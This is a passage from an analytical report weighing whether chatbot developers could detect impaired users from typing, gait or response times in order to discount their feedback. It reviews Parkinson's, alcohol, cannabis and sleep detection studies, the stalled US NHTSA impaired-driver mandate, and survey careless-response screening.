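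An impairment may make some preferences sensible. A person who forgets the start of long instructions may prefer an answer that gives one step at a time and repeats the important parts. Other users may find the same answer tedious. If a developer discounts the first person's rating, the reward model is trained on less evidence about what helps people with poor memories, and the chatbot may become less useful to them.

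The typing studies cannot show which ratings deserve less weight, because they compared typing with diagnoses and test scores and did not ask participants to judge anything like a chatbot's answers. A more direct experiment would ask people with and without mild cognitive impairment to compare answers, some of them wrong, to factual questions, and to repeat some comparisons a week later. If those with impairment chose wrong answers more often, a developer would have a reason to discount their ratings of factual accuracy, but not their opinions on whether an explanation was too long.

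## Studies in daily life

Detection is usually less accurate in daily life, where people make most of the choices about dose, task and phone position that researchers make in a laboratory. The clearest measurement of this loss comes from research on Parkinson's disease, in which one team used the same model to test the same people in a clinic and at home.

### Typing in the clinic and at home

In *Detecting Motor Impairment in Early Parkinson's Disease via Natural Typing Interaction*, Arroyo-Gallego, Ledesma-Carbayo and colleagues (2018) studied 25 people with early Parkinson's disease and 27 healthy people of similar age. Everyone copied a text for 15 minutes on a laptop in the clinic. They then used a computer at home as usual for about a week, while software recorded when they pressed and released keys. The researchers had trained a model on 31 other people, all recorded in a clinic, and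 used it to score each participant's hold times (how long they held down each key). Its AUC was 0.83 in the clinic and 0.76 at home.

With only 52 people, a difference of that size could be due to chance (p = 0.18), but it is the same size as the drop that Alfalahi and colleagues found across many separate studies. The drop would probably have been larger with equal amounts of typing, because the home result used about 112 short windows of typing per person, compared with about 10 in the clinic.

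People typed at much the same speed at home as in the clinic, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the two settings for both median hold time and median flight time. The correlation for the model's scores was lower, at 0.75, and the model classified about one person in five as healthy in one setting and ill in the other. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology* reports that scores from typing in the clinic had a correlation of 0.50 with doctors' ratings of movement, compared with only 0.34 for scores from typing at home.

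The best threshold was also about 40% higher at home than in the clinic, and even with that higher threshold the model wrongly flagged 31% of the healthy people. A company that kept the clinic's threshold would have flagged more of them. Its users would also include people whom Arroyo-Gallego and colleagues excluded, such as those with sleep disorders or those taking sedatives.

A similar drop appears when people report their own health instead of being examined by doctors. In *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* (Iakovakis, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2020), all the test data came from everyday phone use. The AUC was 0.89 for 39 people whom doctors had examined, and 0.79 for 253 people who reported their own health. At a threshold with 90% specificity, the best score detected only 40% of the patients in the larger group. About 1%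 of people over 60 have Parkinson's disease, so only about 4% of those flagged in that age group would have it.

Iakovakis and colleagues suggest that sleep inertia, depression and arthritis may explain the lower accuracy, since all three can affect finger movement. Some people may also have reported their health incorrectly. Among the healthy people, the estimated impairment correlated with age at 0.62, so this model too was partly measuring age.

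### Drinking outside the laboratory

Some studies have tried to detect drinking from movement without giving anyone alcohol. *Smartphone Inference of Alcohol Consumption Levels from Gait* (Arnold, LaRose and Agu, 2015) recorded people's walking for at least two weeks through their own phones, which they carried however they liked. Participants reported the next day how much they had drunk, and the researchers used the data to build an app called AlcoGait. *Learning to Detect Heavy Drinking Episodes Using Smartphone Accelerometer Data* (Killian, Passino and colleagues, 2019) followed 13 students through a day-long bar crawl. The students wore ankle bracelets that measured alcohol escaping through the skin.

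Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) recruited 30 patrons of three bars in Tel Aviv for their study *Virtual Breathalyzer*. Each patron walked once before the first drink and once before leaving, with a phone in a back pocket and a motion-sensing band on one wrist. A police-grade breathalyser measured their alcohol level.

| Study | What the model had to decide | Accuracy | Always guessing the most common answer | Were the test subjects new to the model? |
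|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues | 0–2, 3–6 or more than 6 drinks | 56% | 44% to 51% (chance is 33%) | Probably not |
| Killian and colleagues | Above or below 0.08%, from 10 seconds of motion | 77.5% | 66% | No |
| Nassi and colleagues | Above or below Israel's driving limit, from 8 seconds of walking | 97% | 70% | Yes, but each supplied a sober walk |

AlcoGait's advantage over guessing is uncertain because the published counts conflict. Arnold and colleagues describe 140 usable samples, of which 44% fell in the lowest category, but their table of results covers 209. The lowest category made up 69% of those if the table's rows give the true category, or 51% if its columns do. At 69%, the app would be worse than always guessing "sober". However, 51% is more likely, because 69% doesn't fit the average of 4.6 drinks that they report for the 209 samples.

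On 30 further samples, accuracy rose to 70%, but all nine errors confused the lowest category with the highest. People who tried the app rated its accuracy at 8.9 out of 10 on average, which is higher than these results warrant. A company could easily mistake such ratings for evidence that a detector works.

Killian and colleagues used a better measure of alcohol than next-day memory, but their test of the model was weaker. They assigned the 10-second windows to the training and test sets at random, so windows recorded seconds apart could end up in both. The students also all started the day sober and drank as it went on, so where they were, who they were with and how they held their phones changed along with their alcohol level. The model may therefore have learned to recognise the setting, such as a particular bar, rather than the effects of alcohol.

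One result makes this more plausible. When the researchers kept only the windows that looked like walking, accuracy fell to 65% at best, about what always guessing "sober" would achieve. Laboratory detectors depend on walking, so a model that had learned to recognise a drunken sway should have coped better. (The filter may also have left it with too little data.)

The model caught 70% of the windows from drunk students and wrongly flagged 18% of those from sober students. A quarter of the drunk students' windows it missed came from students with alcohol levels of 0.14% to 0.23%, roughly two to three times the US driving limit. If one window in twenty came from a drunk student, about 17% of the model's flags would be correct. Killian and colleagues propose combining the predictions from a minute or two, but this won't help when a student is dancing, because the model will make the same mistake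 in every window.

The study of bar patrons had by far the best result. Nassi and colleagues tested their models on each person in turn after training them on the others. The models used the difference between each person's two walks, which served as a personal baseline. The best model classified 29 of the 30 people correctly, including all nine who were over the limit of 240 micrograms of alcohol per litre of breath (roughly 0.05% in blood).

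However, that result depends heavily on the chosen limit. When the researchers set it at 220 micrograms instead, only one person moved from the sober group to the drunk group, but the same model's errors rose from one to five. At 380 micrograms, it classified everyone as sober, including the three people over the limit. With 228 measures of movement and only 30 people, a model can easily find patterns that won't recur.

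The phone also contributed little by itself. Without the wristband, the two best types of model had AUCs of 0.38 and 0.57 at the 240 limit, where 0.5 is guessing. The patrons chose how much to drink, as in the bar experiment on choice, but the researchers chose where the phone was placed and when the patrons walked. The study therefore shows how well detection can work when only the dose is uncontrolled.

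### Cannabis, and models that recognise the day

Accuracy is least informative when the state being detected is rare. In *Enhancing Interpretable, Transparent, and Unobtrusive Detection of Acute Marijuana Intoxication* (2025), Bae, Chung and colleagues collected phone and Fitbit data from 33 cannabis users aged 18 to 24 for up to 30 days. Participants rated how high they felt from 0 to 10. The researchers classified five-minute windows as not high, slightly high, or moderately to intensely high. Accuracy was 97% with phone data alone and 99% with Fitbit data added.

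Always answering "not high" would have been right 96.7% of the time, so overall accuracy is less informative than the number of moderate-to-intense windows each model found. Of the 143 such windows, the phone-only model found 87 and the model that also used the Fitbit found 108. About 64% of the phone-only model's flags for that category were correct, compared with 89% for the combined model. These would be good results if the test were fair.

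But Bae and colleagues also split the windows at random between training and test sets. A session of cannabis use lasted 75 minutes on average, so most test windows probably had neighbouring windows from the same session in the training set. Some of the measures, such as minutes awake during the previous night, stay the same for a whole day, and the "not high" windows came mostly from days without any cannabis. A model could therefore score well by identifying the days with cannabis use, without detecting whether the person was high at the time.

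The results are consistent with this. Removing the sleep measures lowered the combined model's F1 score (a summary of how many cases the model finds and how many of its flags are correct) by 24%, while removing location lowered it by 15%. Another possible explanation is that poor sleep is linked to cannabis use the next day. Testing the model on people it had never seen would help distinguish between the two explanations.

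The most influential measure was the time of day. IFLScience's *Smartphone sensors could be used to detect cannabis highs* reports that in an earlier study of 57 young adults, the time and day of the week alone identified 60% of 451 episodes of cannabis use, and adding phone sensors raised this to 90%. The time of day helps because people tend to use cannabis in the evening, but it doesn't show whether a particular person has used it tonight. If a chatbot company used such a detector to decide which feedback to discount, it would be discounting feedback partly because it arrived late in the day.

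### Sleep and the speed of web searches

The largest study of impairment in daily life was about sleep. *Harnessing the Web for Population-Scale Physiological Sensing* (Althoff, Horvitz and colleagues, 2017) combined Microsoft Bing search records with sleep data from wristbands for 31,793 American users. The data covered 3.1 million nights and 75.7 million keystrokes and clicks over 18 months.

Bing's search box sent a request to the server after each keystroke so that it could suggest ways to finish the query. The researchers took the time between two requests that differed by one character as the time of a keystroke, which averaged 225 milliseconds. They also measured how long people took to click on a result. To separate the influences on typing, they fitted this model:

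keystroke time = constant + effect of the key + effect of the time of day + effect of hours awake + effect of time in bed + error

When people wake at the same hour every day, their time awake increases with the time of day, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. Laboratories solve this by keeping people awake at unusual hours. Althoff and colleagues instead relied on having enough users who were already awake at such hours. The table shows how much the average time differed between the best and worst points of each influence.

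| Influence | Keystrokes | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 18% | 23% |
| Time since waking | 19% | 17% |
| Time in bed the night before | 5% | 3% |

Lost sleep had a much smaller effect than the other two. After one night with less than six hours in bed, people typed 1.2% more slowly than after two longer nights. After two short nights in a row, they typed 4.8% more slowly, or about 11 milliseconds per keystroke. The time of day alone accounted for about 40 milliseconds.

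These are associations, and people who sleep badly may also be ill or under stress. The sample was 94% male and excluded searches on phones. But the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared each person with themselves at different times, and the daily rhythm resembled the one found in laboratories. The large number of observations leaves little doubt that people type more slowly, on average, after short nights.

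A company could try to correct for the time of day, but the right correction differs between people. Users who normally went to bed early were slowest at about 4 a.m., and those who went to bed late were slowest at 6 or 7 a.m. Applying the same average correction to everyone would make some people look impaired just because they keep unusual hours.

In *Cognitive rhythms*, Abdullah, Murnane and colleagues (2016) had already tried to track alertness continuously through people's phones without interrupting them, so that technology could adapt to its users. This is different from detecting impairment, because everyone's alertness rises and falls during a normal day. Even if a phone tracked alertness perfectly, a company would still have to decide how alert someone must be for their rating to count.

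### From group averages to one person

Althoff and colleagues could measure a difference of a few milliseconds because timing errors in single keystrokes largely cancel out over millions of keystrokes. One person's typing on one evening has far fewer keystrokes, so the errors cancel out much less.

The first obstacle is that people type at different speeds. Althoff and colleagues give no figure for this variation, but among Park's healthy participants the standard deviation in flight time was about 22% of the average. If typing speeds vary that much among search users and are normally distributed, a random person who has had two short nights will type more slowly than a random rested person about 56% of the time, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

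A personal baseline removes the differences between people, but not the variation from one keystroke to the next. If that variation has a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, a company that knew someone's normal speed exactly would still need about 530 keystrokes to detect a slowdown of 11 milliseconds, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching it. The search data contained only about 2,200 usable keystrokes per user over 18 months. Chatbot users type more than that, but the time of day, the topic and the keyboard would all have to stay the same for the comparison to work.

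A relationship found by comparing people may also fail to hold within one person over time. Lam, Twose and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Use of Smartphone Keystroke Dynamics to Passively Monitor Upper Limb*, which followed 102 people with multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system that can affect movement and thinking. For a year the participants used a special keyboard on their own phones, and every three months they took two tests. One measured how quickly they could put nine pegs into holes and take them out. The other measured how quickly they could match symbols to digits, which indicates how fast they processed information.

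The researchers summarised typing in two scores. The first covered the timing of letters and numbers, and the second covered pauses around corrections and after punctuation, which they expected to reflect thinking. They then separated differences between patients from changes within each patient over time.

The first score tracked the peg test both between patients and within the same patient over time. Patients whose keystrokes were 0.16 seconds slower than others' took 2.5 seconds longer on the peg test, and when a patient's own keystrokes slowed by that much, the test took 1.1 seconds longer. Patients whose pauses, the basis of the second score, were 0.41 seconds longer than others' scored 4.6 points lower on the symbol test. But when a patient's own pauses lengthened by that much, the symbol test score changed by an estimated 0.1 points or so. The data are compatible with a drop of up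 to 2.3 points, so a weaker relationship may exist within patients. Many patients' thinking may also have changed too little in a year for typing to reveal it.

This result is unfavourable for anyone who wants to weigh feedback, because the score meant to track thinking was the one that failed within patients. Despite the difference between patients, these data do not support concluding that a user who starts pausing more has begun to think more slowly. Even the score that succeeded within patients averaged about four weeks of typing around each visit.

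On average across many people, typing is slower at night and after short sleep, but no study here shows that this slowing can be detected in one person's typing at one moment. Lasting movement problems can be detected in individuals with moderate accuracy from days or weeks of typing. The strongest evidence for detecting impairment at a single moment comes from the study of 30 bar patrons, which required a sober walk, a wristband and a phone in a fixed position. Someone rating a chatbot's answer late at night may provide far less data, perhaps only a short message and a click.

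## Cars that must detect impaired drivers

A US law directs the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require almost all new cars to have technology that passively detects impaired drivers and stops or restricts their driving. The law, Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, took effect on 15 November 2021. NHTSA has yet to issue the requirement, partly because it thinks the available detectors make too many mistakes.

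### What Section 24220 requires

The required system could monitor a person's driving for signs of impairment, detect whether their blood alcohol concentration is 0.08% or more, or do both. It must "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation" when it detects either condition, so a warning alone does not seem to be enough.

The system must also work passively. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice asking the public for information, interprets this to mean that nobody in the car has to do anything solely to make the system work. That rules out the ignition interlocks that most states impose on some or all drunk-driving offenders, because the driver has to blow into them. A touch sensor in the start button might qualify, since the driver has to press the button anyway. Collecting typing data from chatbot users would be passive in the same sense.

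NHTSA may issue the rule only if it is practicable and objective and meets a safety need. Practicability depends partly on how the public reacts. A federal appeals court said a safety system would be hard to call practicable if it "so annoyed motorists that they deactivated it". Federal law doesn't stop owners from disabling safety equipment in their own cars, so a system could lose much of its benefit if frequent false alarms led owners to turn it off.

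The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule. In January 2024, NHTSA published its notice, an early step before a formal proposal, but it missed the deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, and requires NHTSA to explain the delay to Congress at least once a year. NHTSA sent the first explanation in December 2024 and the second 14 months later.

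### What the sensors measure

| Method | What it measures | Some obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Breath sensor | Alcohol and carbon dioxide in exhaled air | Mouthwash, or alcohol on clothing |
| Touch sensor | Alcohol in the blood just under the skin of the hand | Gloves, or a sober passenger who presses the button |
| Camera | Gaze, eyelid closure, pupil size and head position | Sunglasses, and the resemblance between drunkenness and drowsiness |
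| Driving behaviour | Weaving, erratic steering and uneven speed | Works only once the car is moving |

The breath and touch sensors come mainly from a research programme that NHTSA and the car industry have run since 2008. Both sensors shine infrared light and infer the amount of alcohol from how much of the light is absorbed or reflected. A driver's breath mixes with air before it reaches the breath sensor, so the sensor estimates the dilution by measuring carbon dioxide, which is far more concentrated in breath than in ordinary air. If the breath has been diluted to a tenth of its original strength, the sensor multiplies its alcohol reading by ten. This also multiplies any error in the reading by ten, which is probably one reason a directed puff is easier to measure than normal breathing.

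Cameras and driving behaviour provide indirect evidence of impairment. NHTSA describes variation in lane position as a sensitive but not specific measure of alcohol impairment, because tired and distracted drivers also weave. Driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed can hide the weaving altogether. Cameras may miss a drunk driver who keeps looking at the road and appears attentive.

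NHTSA's first report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, describes a review of 331 detection systems. The reviewers found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment during driving. The most advanced methods measured alcohol in the body. Cameras were still in research and development, and nobody knew how well alcohol impairment could be detected from the car's movements. These findings are discouraging for a chatbot company, which cannot measure alcohol directly and would have to rely on behaviour.

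Measuring alcohol directly is also an imperfect way to detect impairment. NHTSA points out that regular drinkers may develop tolerance or learn to drive more cautiously, so two people with the same alcohol level can be impaired to different degrees. A perfect alcohol sensor would enforce the legal limit exactly but would not show exactly how impaired each driver is.

### Telling drunk drivers from tired ones

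NHTSA's 2024 notice covers drowsiness and distraction as well as alcohol. It leaves out other drugs because too little is known about how each one affects driving.

The notice describes simulator work in which University of Iowa researchers built a separate algorithm for each of the three conditions. Each algorithm detected the condition it was built for but gave mixed results on drivers with a different one. In rare cases, the algorithms classified drowsy drivers as drunk when they had been given no alcohol. Tailoring the algorithms to individual drivers improved detection of both alcohol and drowsiness, as personal baselines did in the phone studies. NHTSA sees substantial difficulties in doing this for every driver in the country.

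Telling drunk drivers from drowsy or distracted ones matters because the best response depends on the cause. A distracted driver can look back at the road immediately, and a drowsy one can stop for a rest. A drunk driver needs hours to recover, and NHTSA says a warning might make them take more risks.

NHTSA also suggests using the time of day to help confirm that a driver is drowsy or drunk, because most deaths in alcohol-impaired driving crashes occur between 6 p.m. and 3 a.m. Like the cannabis detector built by Bae and colleagues, such a system would rely partly on the time of day, so a sober nurse driving home from a late shift would be more likely to trigger a false alarm than someone driving the same way at noon.

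### Why 99.9% accuracy may not be enough

The second report to Congress, NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), appeared in February 2026 and gives several reasons for not issuing a standard:

- No car in production can passively measure whether a driver is at or above 0.08%.
- Current systems have not shown the necessary precision, speed and reliability. (NHTSA does not specify how fast a system must be.)
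- Error rates near the legal limit are unacceptably high.
- NHTSA needs a repeatable test that tells manufacturers in advance whether a car will pass. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath, but there are no production cars with alcohol sensors to try it on.
- It is unclear what a car should do if it detects impairment while moving, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

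Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and NHTSA warns in its report that even a detector with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes annually, including both stopping sober drivers and missing drunk ones. NHTSA has not decided what accuracy it will require, but it knows of no technology whose makers claim close to 99.9%.

NHTSA does not show how it reached this range, which looks too low for a system in every car. If the detector made one decision per trip, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 227 million mistakes a year. NHTSA's range would make sense if only some cars had the system. For example, if those cars made 5% of all trips, there would be about 11 million mistakes.

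Nearly all of a detector's mistakes would affect sober drivers. The report cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, or about one for every 1,800 trips. If each episode is one trip and the detector is right 99.9% of the time for both drunk and sober drivers, it would stop about 127 million trips by drunk drivers and 227 million by sober ones, and miss 127,000 by drunk drivers. Drunk drivers would account for about 36% of the trips it stopped. The walking detector built by Uche and colleagues, one of the better phone-based systems, had an error rate of about 7%, or 70 times the 0.1% assumed here.

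A sober person who makes 1,000 trips a year would be stopped about once a year on average, but the errors might not be evenly spread. NHTSA asked in its notice whether older drivers and people with disabilities or chronic illnesses would be flagged more often. If a camera mistakes someone's facial features for a sign of drunkenness, it may make the same mistake whenever that person drives.

One option NHTSA has considered for reducing false alarms is to start with a blood alcohol threshold of 0.15%, where sensors may be more accurate, and lower it to 0.08% as the sensors improve. This would keep much of the safety benefit, because drivers at or above 0.15% are involved in nearly two-thirds of alcohol-impaired driving deaths.

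The other is to require two kinds of evidence. A sensor would first check for any trace of alcohol in the car, and the system would intervene only if the person's driving or eye movements also suggested impairment. Hand sanitiser could set off the sensor, but it wouldn't affect driving or eye movements. If each stage wrongly flagged 2% of sober trips for unrelated reasons, only 0.04% of sober trips would be flagged by both. But the system would also miss more drunk drivers. If each stage caught 90% of them independently, the two together would catch only 81%.

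### The case for going ahead

Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), a campaign group, supports the mandate. In *HALT Drunk Driving Law*, it maintains that the technology already exists and cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, that putting it in every new car would save more than 10,000 lives a year. MADD estimates that a breath sensor would initially cost $150 to $200, and that adding impairment detection to an existing camera system could cost as little as a few dollars. In March 2024, the institute urged NHTSA to act faster, CollisionWeek reported.

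MADD and NHTSA disagree partly about what counts as an existing technology. MADD points out that carmakers received the design for a breath sensor in 2025, that the supplier Seeing Machines announced a camera system that detects alcohol impairment, and that another supplier, Smart Eye, expects its system to be in two Japanese models in 2028. NHTSA acknowledges the breath-sensor programme and the Seeing Machines announcement, but says the sensors aren't ready for cars sold to the public and that nobody has independently verified the accuracy it wants. MADD gives no error rates, so its examples show that companies are developing products but not that the products are accurate enough.

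A stronger argument for the mandate is that NHTSA's error figure means little unless it is compared with the lives saved. NHTSA puts the cost of each road death at about $14.1 million, so saving 10,000 lives a year would be worth $141 billion annually, or about $620 for each of the 227 million trips wrongly stopped. Waiting for a second test or taking a taxi would cost most people much less than that. So if a detector were 99.9% accurate, false alarms alone would not make the mandate's costs exceed its benefits.

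The calculation leaves out equipment costs and non-fatal injuries, and it assumes that drivers don't disable the system. The benefit also depends heavily on accuracy, falling to about $62 per wrongly stopped trip at 99% accuracy and about $9 at 93%. A few errors could do far more harm than the average, such as stopping someone who is driving to a hospital or fleeing a wildfire.

The mandate has survived political opposition but has made little progress. House Republicans tried to block it and failed, according to NOLN's *Effort to Block Impaired-Driving Tech Fails* (2026). Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* rejected social media claims that the mandate would put a remote "kill switch" in cars that year. As of 24 October 2026, NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule, according to Fix's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column critical of the mandate.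 Alcohol-impaired driving killed 11,904 people in the United States in 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026), and a White House message on 3 December 2026 urged stronger enforcement against impaired drivers.

### Warnings in Europe

The European Union has required drowsiness detection without waiting for near-perfect accuracy. Under a 2019 regulation, all new cars have had to include a drowsiness and attention warning since July 2024. The system assesses the driver's alertness, for example from steering, and warns a driver who seems drowsy. The car keeps running, and the driver decides what to do. For alcohol, the regulation requires only that cars be easy to fit with an interlock.

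In the simulator research that NHTSA describes, drowsy drivers who received alerts controlled the car better and drifted out of their lane less often than those who did not, although they felt about as sleepy. But NHTSA worries that alerts might teach drivers that it is fine to look away from the road for slightly less time than triggers an alert. Too many false warnings could also lead people to ignore them or switch them off.

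The difference between the European and American systems can be expressed as a simple rule. Let p be the chance that a flagged driver is really impaired, B the benefit of acting if they are, and C the harm of acting if they are not. Acting does more good than harm on average if:

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose a useful warning does 50 times as much good as a needless one does harm. Warnings are then worthwhile if more than about 2% of flagged drivers are impaired. If stopping a car in traffic does as much harm when the driver is sober as it does good when the driver is drunk, stops are worthwhile only if more than half of flagged drivers are drunk. The hypothetical 99.9% detector, with 36% of its flags correct, would easily justify a warning but not a stop. A warning isn't always enough, though, because the driver may keep driving drunk.

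By the same rule, a detector used to discount chatbot ratings can be wrong much more often than one that keeps a car from starting, because losing one rating does little harm. The harm grows if the detector repeatedly flags the same people and their preferences gradually disappear from the training data. They may also never find out, since chatbot users usually can't tell how much weight a company gave their ratings, whereas a sober driver whose car won't start knows something is wrong and can complain.

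## Screening survey and annotation answers by speed and consistency

Survey researchers often discard answers from people who seem not to have read the questions, and some test designers give such answers less weight. This is the closest existing practice to discounting impaired feedback. It targets careless responding, which *More than just noise* defines as failing to read or adequately process the questions, so that the answers don't reflect what the person thinks. Unlike careless people, who aren't trying, drunk or exhausted people may try hard and still answer badly.

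### How the screens work

The simplest screen is a minimum response time. Nobody can read a 30-word question in half a second, so an answer that fast must be a guess. According to *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, researchers usually choose the cut-off by estimating how long an attentive answer takes or by looking at a graph of everyone's response times. If the graph has one hump for rushed answers and another for considered ones, the dip between them is a natural cut-off.

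Researchers can also look for the speed at which answers stop making sense. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students* analysed 33,626 short questionnaires that included ratings of how anxious and how relaxed students felt. People who feel more anxious normally feel less relaxed, but this pattern disappeared in questionnaires answered at one second or less per question. The typical pace was 3.9 seconds per question, and a one-second cut-off flagged only 44 questionnaires (0.13%).

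Other screens flag questionnaires whose answers vary too little. In the same study, these screens flagged between 0.7% and 10.1% of questionnaires, depending on the cut-off. "Anxious" and "relaxed" ratings rose together in the flagged questionnaires, which the researchers took as a sign of carelessness. But if all of a person's answers are nearly the same, those two ratings must also be close, even if the person did feel a little of each.

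A related screen measures the longest run of identical answers. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models* cites a recommended cut-off of more than seven in a row and a warning that the right cut-off is hard to determine, because extremely consistent people also produce long runs. For example, someone may sincerely agree with eight similar statements in a row.

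Attention checks are survey items with only one reasonable answer. Some are bogus statements, such as "I have never used a computer" in an online survey, and others are instructions to select a particular option. Researchers can also check for contradictions by asking about the same thing more than once. In a personality questionnaire, they might split the questions about each trait into two halves and score each half separately. A careful person who scores high on one half for a trait should also score high on the other.

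### An experiment with deliberate carelessness

Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, compared 14 screening measures that respondents can't see with attention checks. In the first of five experiments, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of a man presenting himself as a candidate for promotion, then answered 60 questions about his personality. The researchers randomly assigned the conscripts to answer honestly, to become careless for the last third of the questions, or to be careless throughout.

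| Screen | AUC, careless for the last third | AUC, careless throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between halves of each trait | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Distance from other people's answer patterns | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Average response time | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Three bogus statements | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Longest run of identical answers | No better than chance | 0.64 |

At a 5% false alarm rate, the bogus statements detected 47% of the respondents who were careless throughout, and all the hidden screens combined detected 73%. The 73% is probably too high, because the researchers seem to have fitted and tested the combination on the same people. In the fifth experiment, a similar combination had a perfect AUC of 1, which is unlikely to be repeated in a new sample.

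The result for response time also looks better than it should because the researchers told the careless groups to finish as quickly as possible, so speed partly measured how well people followed that instruction. Like the goggles that imitate drunkenness, the instruction produced the expected behaviour directly. People who are careless for their own reasons may behave differently.

Checking for contradictions worked best overall, but it needs many questions about the same few traits. If a chatbot user rates one answer about tax and another about a recipe, the two ratings can't be checked against each other. Attention checks don't suit ordinary users either, because a company can't easily plant a bogus question in a conversation that someone started for their own purposes. Even in surveys, these checks can confuse careful people, and some studies have found that they wrongly flag many respondents.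 Survey researchers can choose how strictly to screen, and *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data* (Ward and Meade, 2023) gives recommendations for different levels of strictness.

### Rapid guessing in tests

Students who take a test that doesn't affect their grades often guess without reading the questions. In 2005, Steven Wise and Xiaojing Kong proposed measuring this with response time effort, the share of questions a student did not answer with a rapid guess. Researchers commonly treat a student as disengaged if this share is below 90%, according to Henriques, Leventhal and colleagues (2026) in *The Impact of Time of Day on Engagement and Performance*. One way to define a rapid guess is an answer given in less than 10% of the average time for that question, such as under 4 seconds when the average is 40.

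A meta-analysis cited by Henriques and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between response time effort and test performance, compared with 0.33 for students' self-reported effort. This is good evidence that response time effort measures something important, although some students may guess quickly because they don't know the answer.

Researchers can remove all of a disengaged student's answers or only the rapid guesses. If a student rushed six questions out of 50, the first rule would remove all 50 answers and the second would remove six. *An Application of Item Response Time* (Wise and DeMars, 2006) instead uses response time to calculate the score. Its model assumes that a rapid guess has the same chance of being right whatever the student's ability, so the guess provides no information about ability.

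A developer could treat doubtful chatbot ratings in much the same way. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a paid annotator as someone who judges each pair of answers carefully with a fixed probability and otherwise picks at random. Fixing this probability is a simplification, since annotators probably skim long answers more often than short ones. The model also leaves out the harder case of someone who judges carefully but whose preferences have shifted because they are drunk.

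### What screening removes

Henriques and colleagues studied 1,397 first-year university students who took a 50-question online test of ethical reasoning at a time of their choice. They removed students whose response time effort was below 90%.

| Starting time | Students removed | Average score before removal | Average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 11.6% | 30.1 | 32.3 |
| Afternoon | 11.6% | 30.3 | 32.5 |
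| Evening | 14.3% | 29.0 | 31.5 |
| Night | 13.7% | 28.7 | 30.8 |

The published figures imply that the 174 students removed had an average score of about 14, compared with about 6 for pure guessing, so the screen was removing students who did very badly. Removing them raised the overall average from 29.8 to 32.1 but barely changed the gap between students who started during the day and those who started later, which fell from 1.3 questions to 1.2.

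Most of the drop in later scores remained after the rapid guessers were removed. Tiredness may have caused it, or students with jobs or family duties may have been more likely to take the test in the evening and have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores at any hour. Similarly, a chatbot company that removed rushed ratings might find that its late-night ratings still differed from the rest, without knowing whether tiredness was the reason.

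Screening also changes who is represented. Earlier research cited by Henriques and colleagues found that male students were more likely to guess rapidly, and that rapid guessing was also related to language background and socioeconomic status. If these groups have different opinions, removing rapid guessers could shift a survey's results even if every removed answer was worthless. Reweighting the remaining respondents to match the original mix would help, provided that the careful members of each group share the views of the careless ones.

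### Fast carelessness and slow impairment

Tired people sometimes speed up because they stop trying. Henriques and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Wise and colleagues in which schools assigned pupils their testing times. The share of ninth-graders flagged for rapid guessing on a reading test rose from 4.1% at 7 a.m. to 11.6% at 2 p.m. But people who keep trying while sedated or short of sleep often slow down, and a minimum response time can't detect that.

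A separate maximum time wouldn't work nearly as well, because carelessness usually changes response times much more than impairment does. Suppose an attentive person typically takes 20 seconds to compare two answers, a careless person takes 2 and a drunk person takes 24. If times follow a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, about two-thirds of the attentive person's times fall between 12 and 33 seconds.

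| Rule | Careless answers flagged | Attentive answers flagged | Drunk answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than 5 seconds | 97% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Slower than 24 seconds | Almost none | 36% | 50% |

The first rule is excellent at detecting carelessness, but it flags drunk answers even less often than sober ones. The second catches half of the drunk answers but also flags more than a third of the sober ones. If the company used both rules, it would still have the second rule's false alarms.

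Those false alarms would affect some people more than others. *Measuring executive function in control subjects and TBI patients* notes that people take longer to complete questionnaires as they age. In *Questionnaire-Based Everyday Reaction Time*, Roque, Sliwinski and Ram (2020) had 240 older adults answer six short phone surveys a day for two weeks, and found that those with mild cognitive impairment answered significantly more slowly. The result supports treating slow answers as a sign of lasting impairment when a company has many answers from one person.

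A cut-off also has to suit the task. *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people need 4.4 seconds to label a word as positive or negative and 17.3 seconds to rank and label four words. Reading times for chatbot answers vary far more. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word answer takes 15 seconds to read and a 600-word answer takes two and a half minutes.

Unusual answer patterns are just as ambiguous. *Developing Early Markers of Cognitive Decline and Dementia* proposes that several measures Goldammer and colleagues used to detect carelessness could be early signs of dementia. Its preliminary analysis used survey data from 12,554 people to test whether such measures predict dementia over the following eight years. One research team might therefore delete a person's answers as careless while another treats them as a reason to check the person's memory.

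### Fatigue among annotators

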